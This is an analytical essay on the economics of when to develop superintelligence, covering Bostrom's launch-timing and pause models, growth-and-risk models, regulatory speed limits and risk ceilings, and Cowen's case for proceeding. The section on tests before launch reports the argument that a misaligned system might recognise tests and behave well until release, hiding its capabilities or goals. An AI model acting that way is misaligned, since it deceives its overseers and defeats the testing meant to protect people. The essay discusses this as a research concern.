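The discount rate affects the choice between launching and never launching much more than the table suggests. The highest acceptable risk of an immediate launch is 97 percent if a person cares as much about a year of life in the fourth millennium as about next year. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the 1,400 years after a success are worth about 33 years today, the 40 years without superintelligence are worth about 18, and the highest acceptable risk drops to 44 percent.

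Better lives after the launch are a reason to launch sooner, but only up to a point. Even if success were infinitely valuable, Bostrom's formula would recommend an immediate launch only at a risk below (m₀ + d) / (m₀ + d + s), where d is the discount rate. With a 3 percent discount rate and risk that falls 10 percent a year, this limit is about 34 percent. Above it, waiting improves the chance of success faster than death and discounting reduce the value of success, so launching immediately at a 50 percent risk would not be justified, however good the next stage might be.

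In the basic model, a higher discount rate makes people launch later, because they care less about distant centuries of extra life. But if life after success is twice as good, a higher rate can make them launch earlier, because they want the better life soon. In that case, with 50 percent initial risk, raising the rate from 1.5 to 5 percent shortens the best delay from 7.7 years to 5.7.

Bostrom sets risk aversion at a gamma of 0.26, based on studies of how people value extra years of life. Jones's gammas of 1 to 3 describe the value of extra consumption, so the two are not directly comparable. But 0.26 is still low, since a person with that gamma would accept a 40 percent risk of immediate death in exchange for doubling their remaining years. For readers who would refuse that gamble, the best wait is longer than in the last row of the table.

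### Reach capability fast, then pause

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate, and Bostrom's main practical advice depends on when it is fastest. He divides the time before launch into two phases. In Phase 1, nobody has built a system capable enough to launch as superintelligence, so researchers have to study weaker ones. In Phase 2, the system exists but its developers hold it back, so researchers can study it directly, run it under tight restrictions and use it to help with safety work.

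Bostrom therefore assumes a "safety windfall" at the start of Phase 2. In his scenarios, the risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 percent a year for the next five years, and 2 percent a year after that. If the system already existed and the risk fell at 5 percent a year during those five years, the best pause would be 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years for 80 percent.

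Each of these pauses ends exactly when one of the assumed periods of progress ends, so their length mostly reflects Bostrom's assumption about when safety research slows down, which nobody has measured. The first 1.3 years of a pause cut the risk by just under half, so a system that starts with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone still has a 26 percent chance if its developers launch it then.

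In Bostrom's model, a planner who can also speed up Phase 1 should often do so. Suppose the system is ten years away, the launch risk would be 50 percent today, and research in Phase 1 lowers it by 5 percent a year. The best plan is to skip the ten years, if that is possible, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule. The launch risk is then 26 percent, compared with 16 percent for a planner who does not speed up Phase 1 and also pauses for 1.3 years. In the model, the deaths and lost benefits of those ten years outweigh the extra ten percentage points of extinction risk.

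Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on the assumption that the only downside of hurrying is the lost years of research. A crash programme that cut corners, or set off a race, would reach Phase 2 with a more dangerous system and perhaps less freedom to pause.

The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate during it. Bostrom thinks that systems just short of superintelligence are more likely to raise death rates than to lower them at first, because they could help people make bioweapons quickly, whereas new medicines need long trials. If the death rate doubled in Phase 2, the best pause at 20 percent initial risk would fall from 1.3 years to under seven months. If medicine instead cut the death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds, the best pause at 50 percent initial risk would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3 years, or to about 15 years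 with a lower discount rate.

### How a pause could go wrong

A planner in a model can stop at will, but a real pause needs someone to enforce it. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Work may move to less careful developers, or into military programmes that are exempt from the rules. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that progress is explosive when it ends.

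A pause could also become permanent without anyone choosing it. The people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and their successors may then feel the same. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, unless a single dominant country, company or international body controls the timing.

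He most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to make its system safer. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, so it would often be shorter than even the 1.3 years in his main scenarios. A longer pause would need cooperation between competitors or governments, which brings back many of the dangers he lists.

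### Tests before launch

In Bostrom's most elaborate model, unlike the earlier ones, the planner doesn't know the launch risk. The system's initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, and the planner learns about it from tests. There is a new test each time safety work cuts the risk by another 20 percent. A system with a risk of r fails a test with probability r.

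Tests like these can identify a terrible system but can't tell a fairly safe one from a fairly dangerous one. Suppose a system's risk is equally likely to be 5 or 80 percent. If it passes one test, the chance that it is the safer kind rises from 50 to 83 percent, and if it fails, that chance falls to 6 percent. If the risk is instead equally likely to be 10 or 20 percent, passing one test raises the chance that it is the safer kind only to 53 percent.

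The planner launches early if the system keeps passing tests and waits if it fails, instead of choosing a launch date in advance. In one scenario where the system is five years away, this lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average launch risk from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, the planner launches about two years sooner, at a slightly higher average risk. The overall benefit is modest, at most 3.6 percent in any scenario, partly because the model's tests are infrequent and crude.

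A more serious problem is that the model assumes test results reflect how safe a system is. A misaligned system might recognise a test and behave well until its release. Häggström makes this point in *Full speed ahead!* against Amodei's claim that people in the field would know if they had a data centre full of AI geniuses. Häggström argues that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its intelligence, its misalignment or both, and that current systems already show early signs of the awareness this would require. If dangerous systems pass a test as often as safe ones, the planner learns nothing from a pass. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if decision-makers are willing to delay a launch when the results are bad.

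### Priority for the worst off

The best launch date differs for each person. In the illustration, an 80-year-old with a 10 percent yearly chance of death should want to launch after two years, when the risk is 33 percent. A 20-year-old who expects sixty more years should prefer to wait about nine years, until the risk is 8 percent. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

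Many ethical theories give extra weight to helping the worst off, a position called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor would benefit most from one. He notes that people in poor countries have less time to wait, since they have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

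The argument depends on who counts as badly off. Old people could count as worse off because they have few years left, or as better off because they have already had many. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune and living much longer adds little. The young would then have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the best launch date would be significantly later.

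Bostrom rejects this view because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which successful AI might remove. He also cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their remaining time, but it doesn't show that they would accept a large risk to their grandchildren's lives to get more of it.

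### What the models leave out about people's wishes

The most common objection to the paper is that it ignores future generations. Bostrom replied in the online discussion that he considers the person-affecting view only one component of a more plausible view, but thinks it worth working out what it implies. He also pointed out that his earlier papers, including *Astronomical Waste*, worked out the impersonal view, and that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people in the distant future.

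This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation. But the results change a lot if existing people care even a little about what comes after them. If people in the illustration would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations, they would wait about 16 years instead of 7.7, and the launch risk would drop from 11 percent to 2 percent. Bostrom's advice for existing people therefore holds only for those who put almost no weight on humanity's future.

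Critics also say that the paper leaves out much of what existing people want, such as a good life for their children, the survival of humanity, or a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that AI could explain the world to people better than anyone does now. The paper had already discussed family. Bostrom expects family members' wishes roughly to cancel out, because parents may want a later launch for their children's sake, while children may want an earlier one for their parents' sake.

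The wish for humanity to continue does not cancel out in this way, because nobody has an opposite wish of similar strength. Bostrom said it belongs in an analysis of extinction risk, which he has postponed. But people alive now have this wish, so even a person-affecting view should count it if that view counts people's preferences and not just their years of healthy life.

### Certain deaths and shared gambles

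In a footnote, Bostrom says that the launch risk can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A 97 percent chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second plan monstrous, but it is the better of the two for anyone who cares about future generations, because it leaves survivors.

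Bostrom replied that the first model was meant to show only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97 percent, not that a risk that high is acceptable. He added that killing people selected by lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, and that a lottery leaves some people dead and others alive, which matters to anyone who cares about equal outcomes.

These are good reasons not to treat the two plans as the same, but the models leave them all out. The objection also applies to his later results, with smaller numbers. A launch at 26 percent risk has the same effect on life expectancy as a plan that is certain to kill two billion people. Someone who would reject that plan needs a reason to prefer the shared gamble other than a gain in average life expectancy.

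Failure could also be worse than death, for instance if a few people used AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom argues that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, and that people could therefore tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment. That follows only if the survivors would have lives worth living. If a failed launch were as bad as a successful one is good, the best wait in the illustration would rise from 7.5 to 11 years, and the acceptable risk would halve.

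### Longer lives without superintelligence

The case for hurrying is much weaker if people can live longer some other way. Critics complained that Bostrom calculates what would happen if mortality fell without superintelligence but never estimates how likely that is. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but noted that such progress has been slow and that new treatments might be too expensive to help most of the world. AI short of superintelligence could speed up the research, which he counts as another reason to pause late.

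Partial success in medicine would delay the best launch date only a little. If ordinary research halved the death rate immediately, the best wait in the illustration would rise from 7.5 to about 11 years. The delay would be much longer if medicine largely defeated ageing. Bostrom's example is a 90 percent fall in age-related decline within five years. Waiting fifty years would then harm people no more than waiting ten years does today, and the launch risk could fall to almost nothing in that time.

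Some critics proposed cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it works, people who die during a long wait might still benefit from a safe launch. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that current methods already preserve people well enough, but he considers the social obstacles formidable because hardly anyone has signed up in decades.

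### Would earlier generations have been right to gamble?

The same reasoning would have allowed earlier generations to gamble. Suppose people in 1800 had a machine with a 10 percent chance of giving them 1,400 more years and a 90 percent chance of killing everyone. By Bostrom's first model, they should have used it, because any chance of success above about 3 percent was enough. If they had, most likely nobody born since would have existed.

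People following the timing model would be only a little more careful. If the machine's risk had fallen by 1 percent a year, people with 40 years left to live would have waited 26 years and then used it at a risk of 69 percent. Almost everyone alive today is glad nobody took such a gamble, and people in 2200 would have the same reason to be glad if we don't take one. Bostrom's general reply is that the person-affecting view is only one component of a fuller ethics. This is the best answer available, but it means his models can't settle the choice between launching and waiting without the other components.

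### Häggström's critique

The paper shocked Häggström, who credits Bostrom as one of the main influences on his views about AI. He calls its restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom make a case for speed and then disown it as just a calculation. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing what to publish now and what to postpone to a future that may never come.

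He is particularly critical of cases in which the model favors launching at a 95 percent risk, which arise only under extreme assumptions. In the basic model, launching immediately at that risk is best only if safety never improves, and with a 3 percent discount rate it is best never to launch. In many of the high-risk cases in Bostrom's tables, the best choice is to wait for years, so "full speed ahead" is not a fair summary of them and is closer to Bostrom's advice about Phase 1.

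Häggström also guesses that ordinary people, if asked, would refuse even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000, and would think the question absurd. He has no survey to support this, but if he is right, either Bostrom's gamma is far too low for most people or they care about things that Bostrom's models omit.

Häggström's other main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches superintelligence. Bostrom answered a similar complaint from another critic by saying that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the risks. Bostrom also expects that the people who decide about AI will not be those with the most legitimate claim to do so.

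Häggström fears that those people will take the paper literally, and says the thought of policymakers reading it gives him nightmares. He worries most about Amodei, who he thinks is clever enough to see the flaws in the argument but highly motivated to believe it. Bostrom accepts that people may well quote the paper selectively. A leader who wanted to hurry could quote "swift to harbor" and leave out the pause, although in many of the riskier cases in Bostrom's models, hurrying is worthwhile only because of the pause.

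## Working out whether faster progress raises or lowers total risk

Bostrom's case for hurrying depends on the people who would die during a delay. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argue for speed by considering only humanity's long-term survival. They object that earlier models treated a halt in progress as perfectly safe, which it isn't if dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons already exist. They conclude that the pace of progress with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

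### Less time at each dangerous level

Suppose existing technology carries a 0.1 percent chance of existential catastrophe each year, and the world needs another 100 years of progress at today's pace before new inventions make it safe. The chance of catastrophe on the way is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5 percent. At double the pace the same progress takes 50 years, and the chance falls to 4.9 percent.

In general, the total danger is a sum over levels of technology:

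X = (hazard per year at each level × years spent at that level), added up over all levels

The chance of survival is e^(−X), where X is the hazard added up over all time. Doubling the pace halves the time spent at each level, which halves X. If the hazard never falls towards zero, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any pace. In this simple model, speeding up therefore either raises the chance of survival or leaves it unchanged, and stopping permanently makes catastrophe certain.

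An earlier version of the paper, with the same title (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), illustrates this with a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would then have to get through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. For the present hazard, it uses 0.1 percent a year, a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change. Natural disasters add very little to that figure, since one estimate puts the natural risk of extinction below 1 in 870,000 a year.

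Faster progress can still put people alive today in more danger. Suppose the next 50 years of progress at today's pace carry a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the following 50 carry 0.5 percent, and the world is safe after that. At today's pace, the risk is about 5 percent over the first 50 years and 26 percent in total. At double the pace, both periods fit into the first 50 years, and the total risk is 14 percent. The faster pace is therefore better for someone who cares about the long future but worse for someone who cares only about the next 50 years. In slides for the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow down.

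In Bostrom's models, concern for the long future favored waiting. The conclusions differ because the main danger in those models is a transition risk that falls as researchers work on it, whereas the danger here is a state risk that continues until technology advances.

### When the danger comes from the pace

Faster progress doesn't change a fixed transition risk. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on an early draft made this point with Bostrom's picture of invention as drawing balls from an urn that may contain a deadly black one. Drawing faster brings the same balls out sooner, so it doesn't change the chance that one of them is black.

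But the risk of an invention may depend on how quickly it follows the last one. A developer that trains four generations of AI in one year instead of four years has less time to find out what went wrong with each. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the yearly hazard from new technology as proportional to the pace of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). The number of years needed for a given amount of progress is proportional to 1/pace, so the total transition hazard is proportional to pace^(ζ−1). This total stays constant when ζ is 1 and rises with the pace when ζ is above 1.

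The table adds a transition risk of about 5 percent, at today's pace, to the first example of 100 years at 0.1 percent.

| Pace | State risk alone | Total risk, ζ = 1 | Total risk, ζ = 2 | Total risk, ζ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 18% | 22% | 20% | 19% |
| Today's | 9.5% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Double | 4.9% | 9.5% | 14% | 22% |
| Four times | 2.5% | 7.2% | 20% | 56% |

With ζ at 2, the safest pace is about 1.4 times today's. With ζ at 3, it is exactly today's, and going four times as fast is disastrous. This pattern agrees with a passage from the December 2025 version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace, there can be a limit to how fast it is safe to go, but the safest pace stays above zero "as long as there is any state risk at all". If all the danger came from new inventions and none from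 existing ones, stopping would be safest.

### Paying for safety

The argument so far doesn't guarantee that the world ever becomes safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect it to because, as in Jones's models, people will give up more income for safety as they get richer. Danger would then rise while new technology arrives and fall once people can afford to control it. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with the idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer. Growth brings the safer period closer. Even the expectation of growth can help, because a better future gives people more reason to protect it now.

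The first of the 2024 version's two main conditions is that safety spending must be able to outpace the danger. This means the hazard would fall if society kept its consumption at today's level and put all further growth into safety.

Second, gamma must be above 1. A planner accepts more risk only while it brings enough extra consumption. At a gamma of 1.5, 1 percent more consumption is worth about a third as much to a society ten times richer, so once the value of the future has levelled off, the planner tolerates about a third of the hazard. At a gamma of 1, which is log utility, 1 percent more consumption is worth the same at any income. The tolerated hazard still falls as the future becomes more valuable, but only in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. Added up over time, the hazard grows without limit, as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does, so catastrophe is eventually certain.

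Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a planner with a gamma of 1.5 and economic growth of 2 percent a year. The hazard is 0.1 percent a year today, peaks in about 25 years and eventually falls by only 0.4 percent of its value a year. Humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving. A sudden leap that brings technology forward by ten years raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, so a one-off transition risk of just over 1 percent would cancel the gain.

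*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that models in which societies prioritize safety more as they get richer seem consistent with the data. However, a country gets most of the benefit of paying for cleaner air but only a small part of the benefit of paying to prevent extinction. Growiec and Prettner accept that the danger should follow the curve unless something like poor coordination prevents it. Poor coordination is a large exception in AI, where several companies and countries compete.

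According to a forum *Summary* of his work, Thorstad had a different objection to the 2020 version. In that version consumption drove the danger, but new technology probably drives the worst risks. In the 2024 version, technology raises the hazard directly and the curve still appears, which answers this objection, provided safety spending can keep up.

### If policy does not keep up

Safety may improve only with time, for example because governments need years to agree on treaties. Faster technological progress can then raise total risk, because it brings new dangers sooner without bringing the treaties sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard equals the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², with t in years. Suppose the hazard starts at 1 percent a year. If technology grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + t, the total risk over all future time is about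 2 percent. If technology grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, the total risk reaches 46 percent within 1,000 years and eventually approaches 100 percent.

This example matters for AI because the main result assumes that everything affecting the danger speeds up equally. Faster progress in both vaccines and the engineering of viruses might make the world safer, but faster progress in engineering viruses alone would not. AI companies can speed up capabilities much more than safety research, treaties or the training of inspectors. When they do, the second example is a better guide than the first.

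AI risk may also be mostly transition risk. Jones's models treat it that way, with ζ equal to 1, so the speed of development has no direct effect on the total. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of speed on this kind of risk is ambiguous. They do find that good policy makes speed safer, because a faster pace prompts a planner to spend more on safety. Once that spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as:

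ζ < 1 + β / (γ − 1)

Here β measures how strongly the hazard responds to sacrifices for safety. If β and gamma are both 2, the limit is 3 instead of 1. But this assumes that the same safety effort can cover several experiments at once, as monitoring wastewater for new diseases does. The assumption doesn't hold for protective equipment that every laboratory needs separately, or for a small group of researchers who can test only one AI model at a time.

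A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* suggested that stagnation might be better if the danger is low now but will peak at a very high level. Permanent stagnation wouldn't work under any constant hazard, but a long delay could, if it reduced the danger of the peak faster than state risk accumulated. The commenter also proposed spending a larger share of resources on safety without changing the pace of growth, which avoids most of this dispute.

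Popular accounts drop these conditions. *AI acceleration*, an article about the 2024 version in the newsletter Faster, please!, ends by warning that "slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all". Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that they are not arguing against regulating the use of risky technologies. Part of the benefit they find in growth is that it brings strict regulation sooner.

### Learning before acting

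In these models the planner knows how dangerous each technology is. If nobody knows yet, waiting may be worthwhile just to find out.

Suppose a technology has a 90 percent chance of being harmless and producing a benefit of 100, and a 10 percent chance of being harmful and causing a loss of 400. Nobody can withdraw it once it is in wide use. Adopting it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50. Suppose waiting a few years reduces the benefit to 90 but reveals whether the technology is harmful. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.9 × 90 = 81, because society never adopts the harmful version. Even if waiting revealed only a quarter of harmful technologies, its expected value would be 51, slightly more than adopting now.

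*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models adoption across many sectors while society learns about the risks. The best path is gradual and typically convex, meaning that adoption starts slowly and speeds up later. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster growth in that productivity makes the best path slower despite the larger benefits, because the technology would also do more harm if it turned out badly. Companies adopt too fast when they don't bear all the damage. Applying one rule to every sector helps but generally isn't enough.

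Waiting is much less useful if people learn about harms only by using the technology. In the example above, a wait that revealed nothing would be worth 41, less than adopting at once. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, finds that such learning by doing generally favors faster adoption because it reveals the harms. This is a good argument for trying out a medical chatbot in a few hospitals, but a poor one for dangers that appear only in the most capable systems or that nobody could undo, because the first use to reveal the danger might also cause a catastrophe.

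*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that nobody can scale back down. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may care too little about harm to others or gain too much from success. The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants.

The proposed solution is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if the decision were its own, given what it knows so far, and makes that level a hard cap. The company may choose any level up to the cap, which changes as evidence comes in. For example, a regulator might let a developer double the size of its systems this year, then allow another doubling only if tests on the first go well.

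Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better worst-case result than the speed limit, whatever the company knows. Companies in their model are, if anything, too keen to scale up, so one that chooses to stay below the cap probably has bad news or wants to wait for more information, and its caution benefits everyone else too. Of the policies with the best worst-case result, the speed limit is also the only one that a regulator would never later want to abandon. Otherwise, companies might bet on the rules changing. The result still holds if the extra time lets researchers reduce the danger as well as learn about it.

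The guarantee depends on the regulator's judgment. A regulator that wrongly believes a system is safe will set the cap too high, and the company may have no reason to stay below it. The regulator must also be able to measure how far the company has scaled and stop it from going further.

### A risk ceiling and a deadline

Proposals to pace AI often promise to limit both danger and delay. The limit on danger might be a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per company per month. The limit on delay is meant to keep a rival from overtaking the developers who slow down. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) works out when a regulator can meet both limits.

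In Gan's model, a developer divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable AI, and safety research. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that lowers the danger of every later system:

hazard = (danger of running the current system + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

The scenario starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. No milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, so the whole period can last at most 30 months. The maximum hazard is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies.

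Without any safety knowledge, just running the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes 17.2 months. If safety research were half as productive, the work would take more than 34 months, and it would be impossible to keep both promises under any rule.

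Gan's policy for keeping both is to spend the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then develop the stronger systems at the original speed. Computing power doubles every six months, so after a year the developer can repeat its original research with an eighth of its computers instead of half. The rest continue safety research. This policy leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years, including all of the value in the first two.

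These results depend on the level of safety research productivity that a regulator can be sure of. A productivity of 1 in the table is the value that Gan fits to the scenario. At that value, a month of ordinary safety work removes 8.3 percent of all later danger.

| Lowest productivity the regulator must allow for | Can it keep both promises? | Five-year customer value lost | Remaining risk at that productivity |
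|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | | |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | | |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% | 8% |
| 1 | Yes | 4.1% | 8% |

The last row uses a cheaper version of the policy, which starts with 7.5 months of safety work. Better evidence about safety research would be very valuable, because it would let a regulator make the same promises at a third of the cost.

The inputs are judgments, not measurements. Gan takes the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then fits the productivity of safety research to the same group's judgment that strict outside risk assessments would cut the risk to 40 percent. If the group had said 60 percent, the fitted productivity would have been less than half as high, and no rule could have achieved both promised results. Gan also assumes that developers obey the rules, that someone can measure the monthly hazard, and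 that the danger ends when the strongest system arrives.

If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down could do harm, for the reason Trammell and Aschenbrenner give. One proposal, which reserves fixed shares of computing power for customers and safety, would then raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous systems would run for longer. A year's pause at the start would still lower the risk by 4.7 points, because the first system is fairly safe and the developer would return with more computers and pass through the later, more dangerous levels faster. That benefit could disappear if the hazard rises more than in proportion to speed.

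Gan's timing results also bear on Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later. In the basic scenario, a year's pause for safety research is best at the start, when it cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Waiting until about month 9 is better if stronger systems triple the productivity of safety research and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless. Bostrom's advice holds in this model only with both assumptions, and even then, pausing later instead of immediately lowers the risk only from 30 to 27 percent.

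A monthly ceiling can also sound safer than it is. Gan's ceiling allows a combined hazard of about 4.9 percent a month for the three companies. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total risk would be 77 percent, slightly higher than at full speed. The policy above has a much lower total risk only because its hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time.

### Before saying that speed is safer

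Someone who claims that faster AI progress would lower the total risk needs answers to these questions:

1. How dangerous is the world already? At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, reaching safety ten years sooner avoids about 1 percentage point of risk. At 1 percent a year, it avoids nearly 10.
2. Would advanced AI end that danger? If it left nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as threatening as before, its early arrival would not shorten anyone's exposure to them.
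3. How does the risk of building AI change with the pace? If doubling the pace more than doubles the yearly hazard, the transition itself becomes more dangerous. Nobody has measured this.
4. What would speed up? A general rise in scientific progress includes defences, but a larger budget for training AI models may not.
5. What would developers do with extra time? A year of productive safety research could be worth far more than a year of lower state risk, while a year of running dangerous systems without such research could be worse than no delay.
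6. Which years count? A faster pace can lower the risk over all future time and still raise it during the lives of the people who are asked to accept it.

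## Testing the claim that the next stage cannot be stopped

All these comparisons assume that someone can choose how fast AI develops. If nobody can, there is little point in calculating the best launch date or the safest pace. Tyler Cowen and Richard Sutton argue that the next stage is coming whatever people want. Cowen bases his argument on history, and Sutton bases his on the nature of intelligence. Economists who model competition between AI companies give a more specific reason to expect that nobody will stop.

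### Cowen's case for going ahead

Cowen begins the 2023 Marginal Revolution essay by saying that recent life has been unusual for Americans. Nearly all have lived under American dominance, which kept them fairly safe, and without any radical change in technology. Cowen thinks AI will end this calm, and that wars and tensions abroad may too.

Cowen then argues that nobody can foresee what follows such a change, just as nobody in Gutenberg's time knew what printing would do. The press helped bring about modern science and industry, but also the wars of religion and the spread of Lenin's and Hitler's writings. Cowen thinks that anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, under which every specific forecast is unlikely, including extinction. He also says that people who argue about AI for a long time grow gloomy because destruction is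 easier to describe than how a complicated future society would hold together.

Cowen argues that humanity should go ahead with AI despite this uncertainty. He thinks the calm is ending with or without AI, so the question is whether people "at least get something for our trouble". He says AI offers cheap intelligence, help against other existential risks and a longer period of American leadership. He sees no case for waiting and getting a Chinese version of the same problem, and thinks countries that can't make the United Nations work won't agree on AI either. He also supports continued work on making AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it.

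The argument is weakest where it moves from "the calm is ending" to "go ahead". Someone can accept that AI will disrupt the economy and still ask whether companies should build superintelligence in 2028 or in 2040. Cowen considers the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. Zvi Mowshowitz answered that people who have to fly eventually should spend the time before the flight making the plane safer. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner also rejects the choice between shutting everything down and simply going ahead, and proposes a crash programme of safety research, like the one that produced Covid vaccines.

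Cowen also applies his agnosticism selectively. He says nobody can predict even the medium-term results of a radical technology, yet he expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably and is confident that international cooperation will fail. Consistent agnosticism would cover the benefits of AI as well as the harms, and would give no reason to prefer going ahead to waiting.

### Uncertainty does not make a danger small

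*AI risks* (2023), a blog post from the same week as the essay, lists several replies to it. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander accused Cowen of reasoning that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but few people would conclude that they were safe.

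Alexander then considers a better version of Cowen's argument, that the risk may be low because none of the hundred or so major inventions since farming has killed everyone. He counters that about a dozen times, a more intelligent human species has arisen from an earlier one, and each time the earlier one disappeared. This record is no better a guide, since those species died out over very long periods, for reasons scientists still debate. But the first record suggests a risk of nearly 0 percent and the second nearly 100 percent, so anyone who relies on one of them has to explain why it is the right one.

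Even if extinction is one of a hundred possible outcomes, that doesn't make its chance 1 percent, because the outcomes aren't equally likely. Anyone could also lower the figure by splitting the harmless outcomes into more kinds.

Alexander's own rule is also faulty. He says that someone with no idea whether a statement is true should give it a 50 percent chance. But extinction, lasting prosperity and permanent dictatorship exclude one another, so they can't all have a 50 percent chance. His criticism of Cowen doesn't depend on the rule. Cowen calls extinction a "distant possibility" without giving a number. The number matters because even a 5 percent risk is slightly more than Charles Jones's planner would accept for faster growth alone, at a gamma of 2.

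Mowshowitz agrees with Cowen about almost every other technology, including the AI systems of 2023, but draws the opposite conclusion from Cowen's agnosticism about advanced AI. He argues that humans shape the Earth because nothing more capable competes with them, and that if something more intelligent took over that role, most of the goals it might have would leave no room for people. This argument doesn't depend on a detailed account of how AI takes over, so Cowen's complaint about long chains of speculation doesn't apply. Mowshowitz adds that people who had just discovered fire could have correctly predicted, in rough terms, that humans would come to dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals value.

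The problem with the phrase "most of the goals it might have" is that some goals are far more likely than others, because developers train an AI on human writing and reward behaviour that people like. The AI may still end up with goals that only resemble the intended ones. Mowshowitz gives a good reason not to call the danger remote, but he doesn't show that disaster is the most likely result.

More recently, Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answers that such people have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that it paid off well. Someone who expects a boom followed by a catastrophe should still buy shares for the boom, and nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so we can learn little about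 extinction risk from share prices.

### Whether printing and fire are fair comparisons

Cowen overstates how little people foresaw. In 1487, thirty years before Luther's protest, Pope Innocent VIII ordered printers to get the Church's approval for their books, because he feared that presses would spread heresy. He was right about one of the main dangers, though he didn't foresee modern science. Most forecasts of AI risk likewise identify a danger without describing the society that follows.

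Printing and fire also left people time to correct their mistakes. When a town burned down, its neighbours could start building in stone. A dangerous book could cause harm only after people read it and acted on it. The Thirty Years' War, among the worst of the wars of religion, killed several million people, or around 1 percent of humanity, but Europe recovered. Neither technology could make plans or resist the people using it.

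Only survivors can look back on a technology, which biases the record even when a disaster doesn't cause extinction. Europeans remember the ships that first crossed the Atlantic as a great achievement, but those ships also brought smallpox and measles to the Americas, where epidemics and conquest killed most of the population. The crews' descendants have written most of the histories, so a list of inventions that turned out well leaves out many of the people those inventions harmed.

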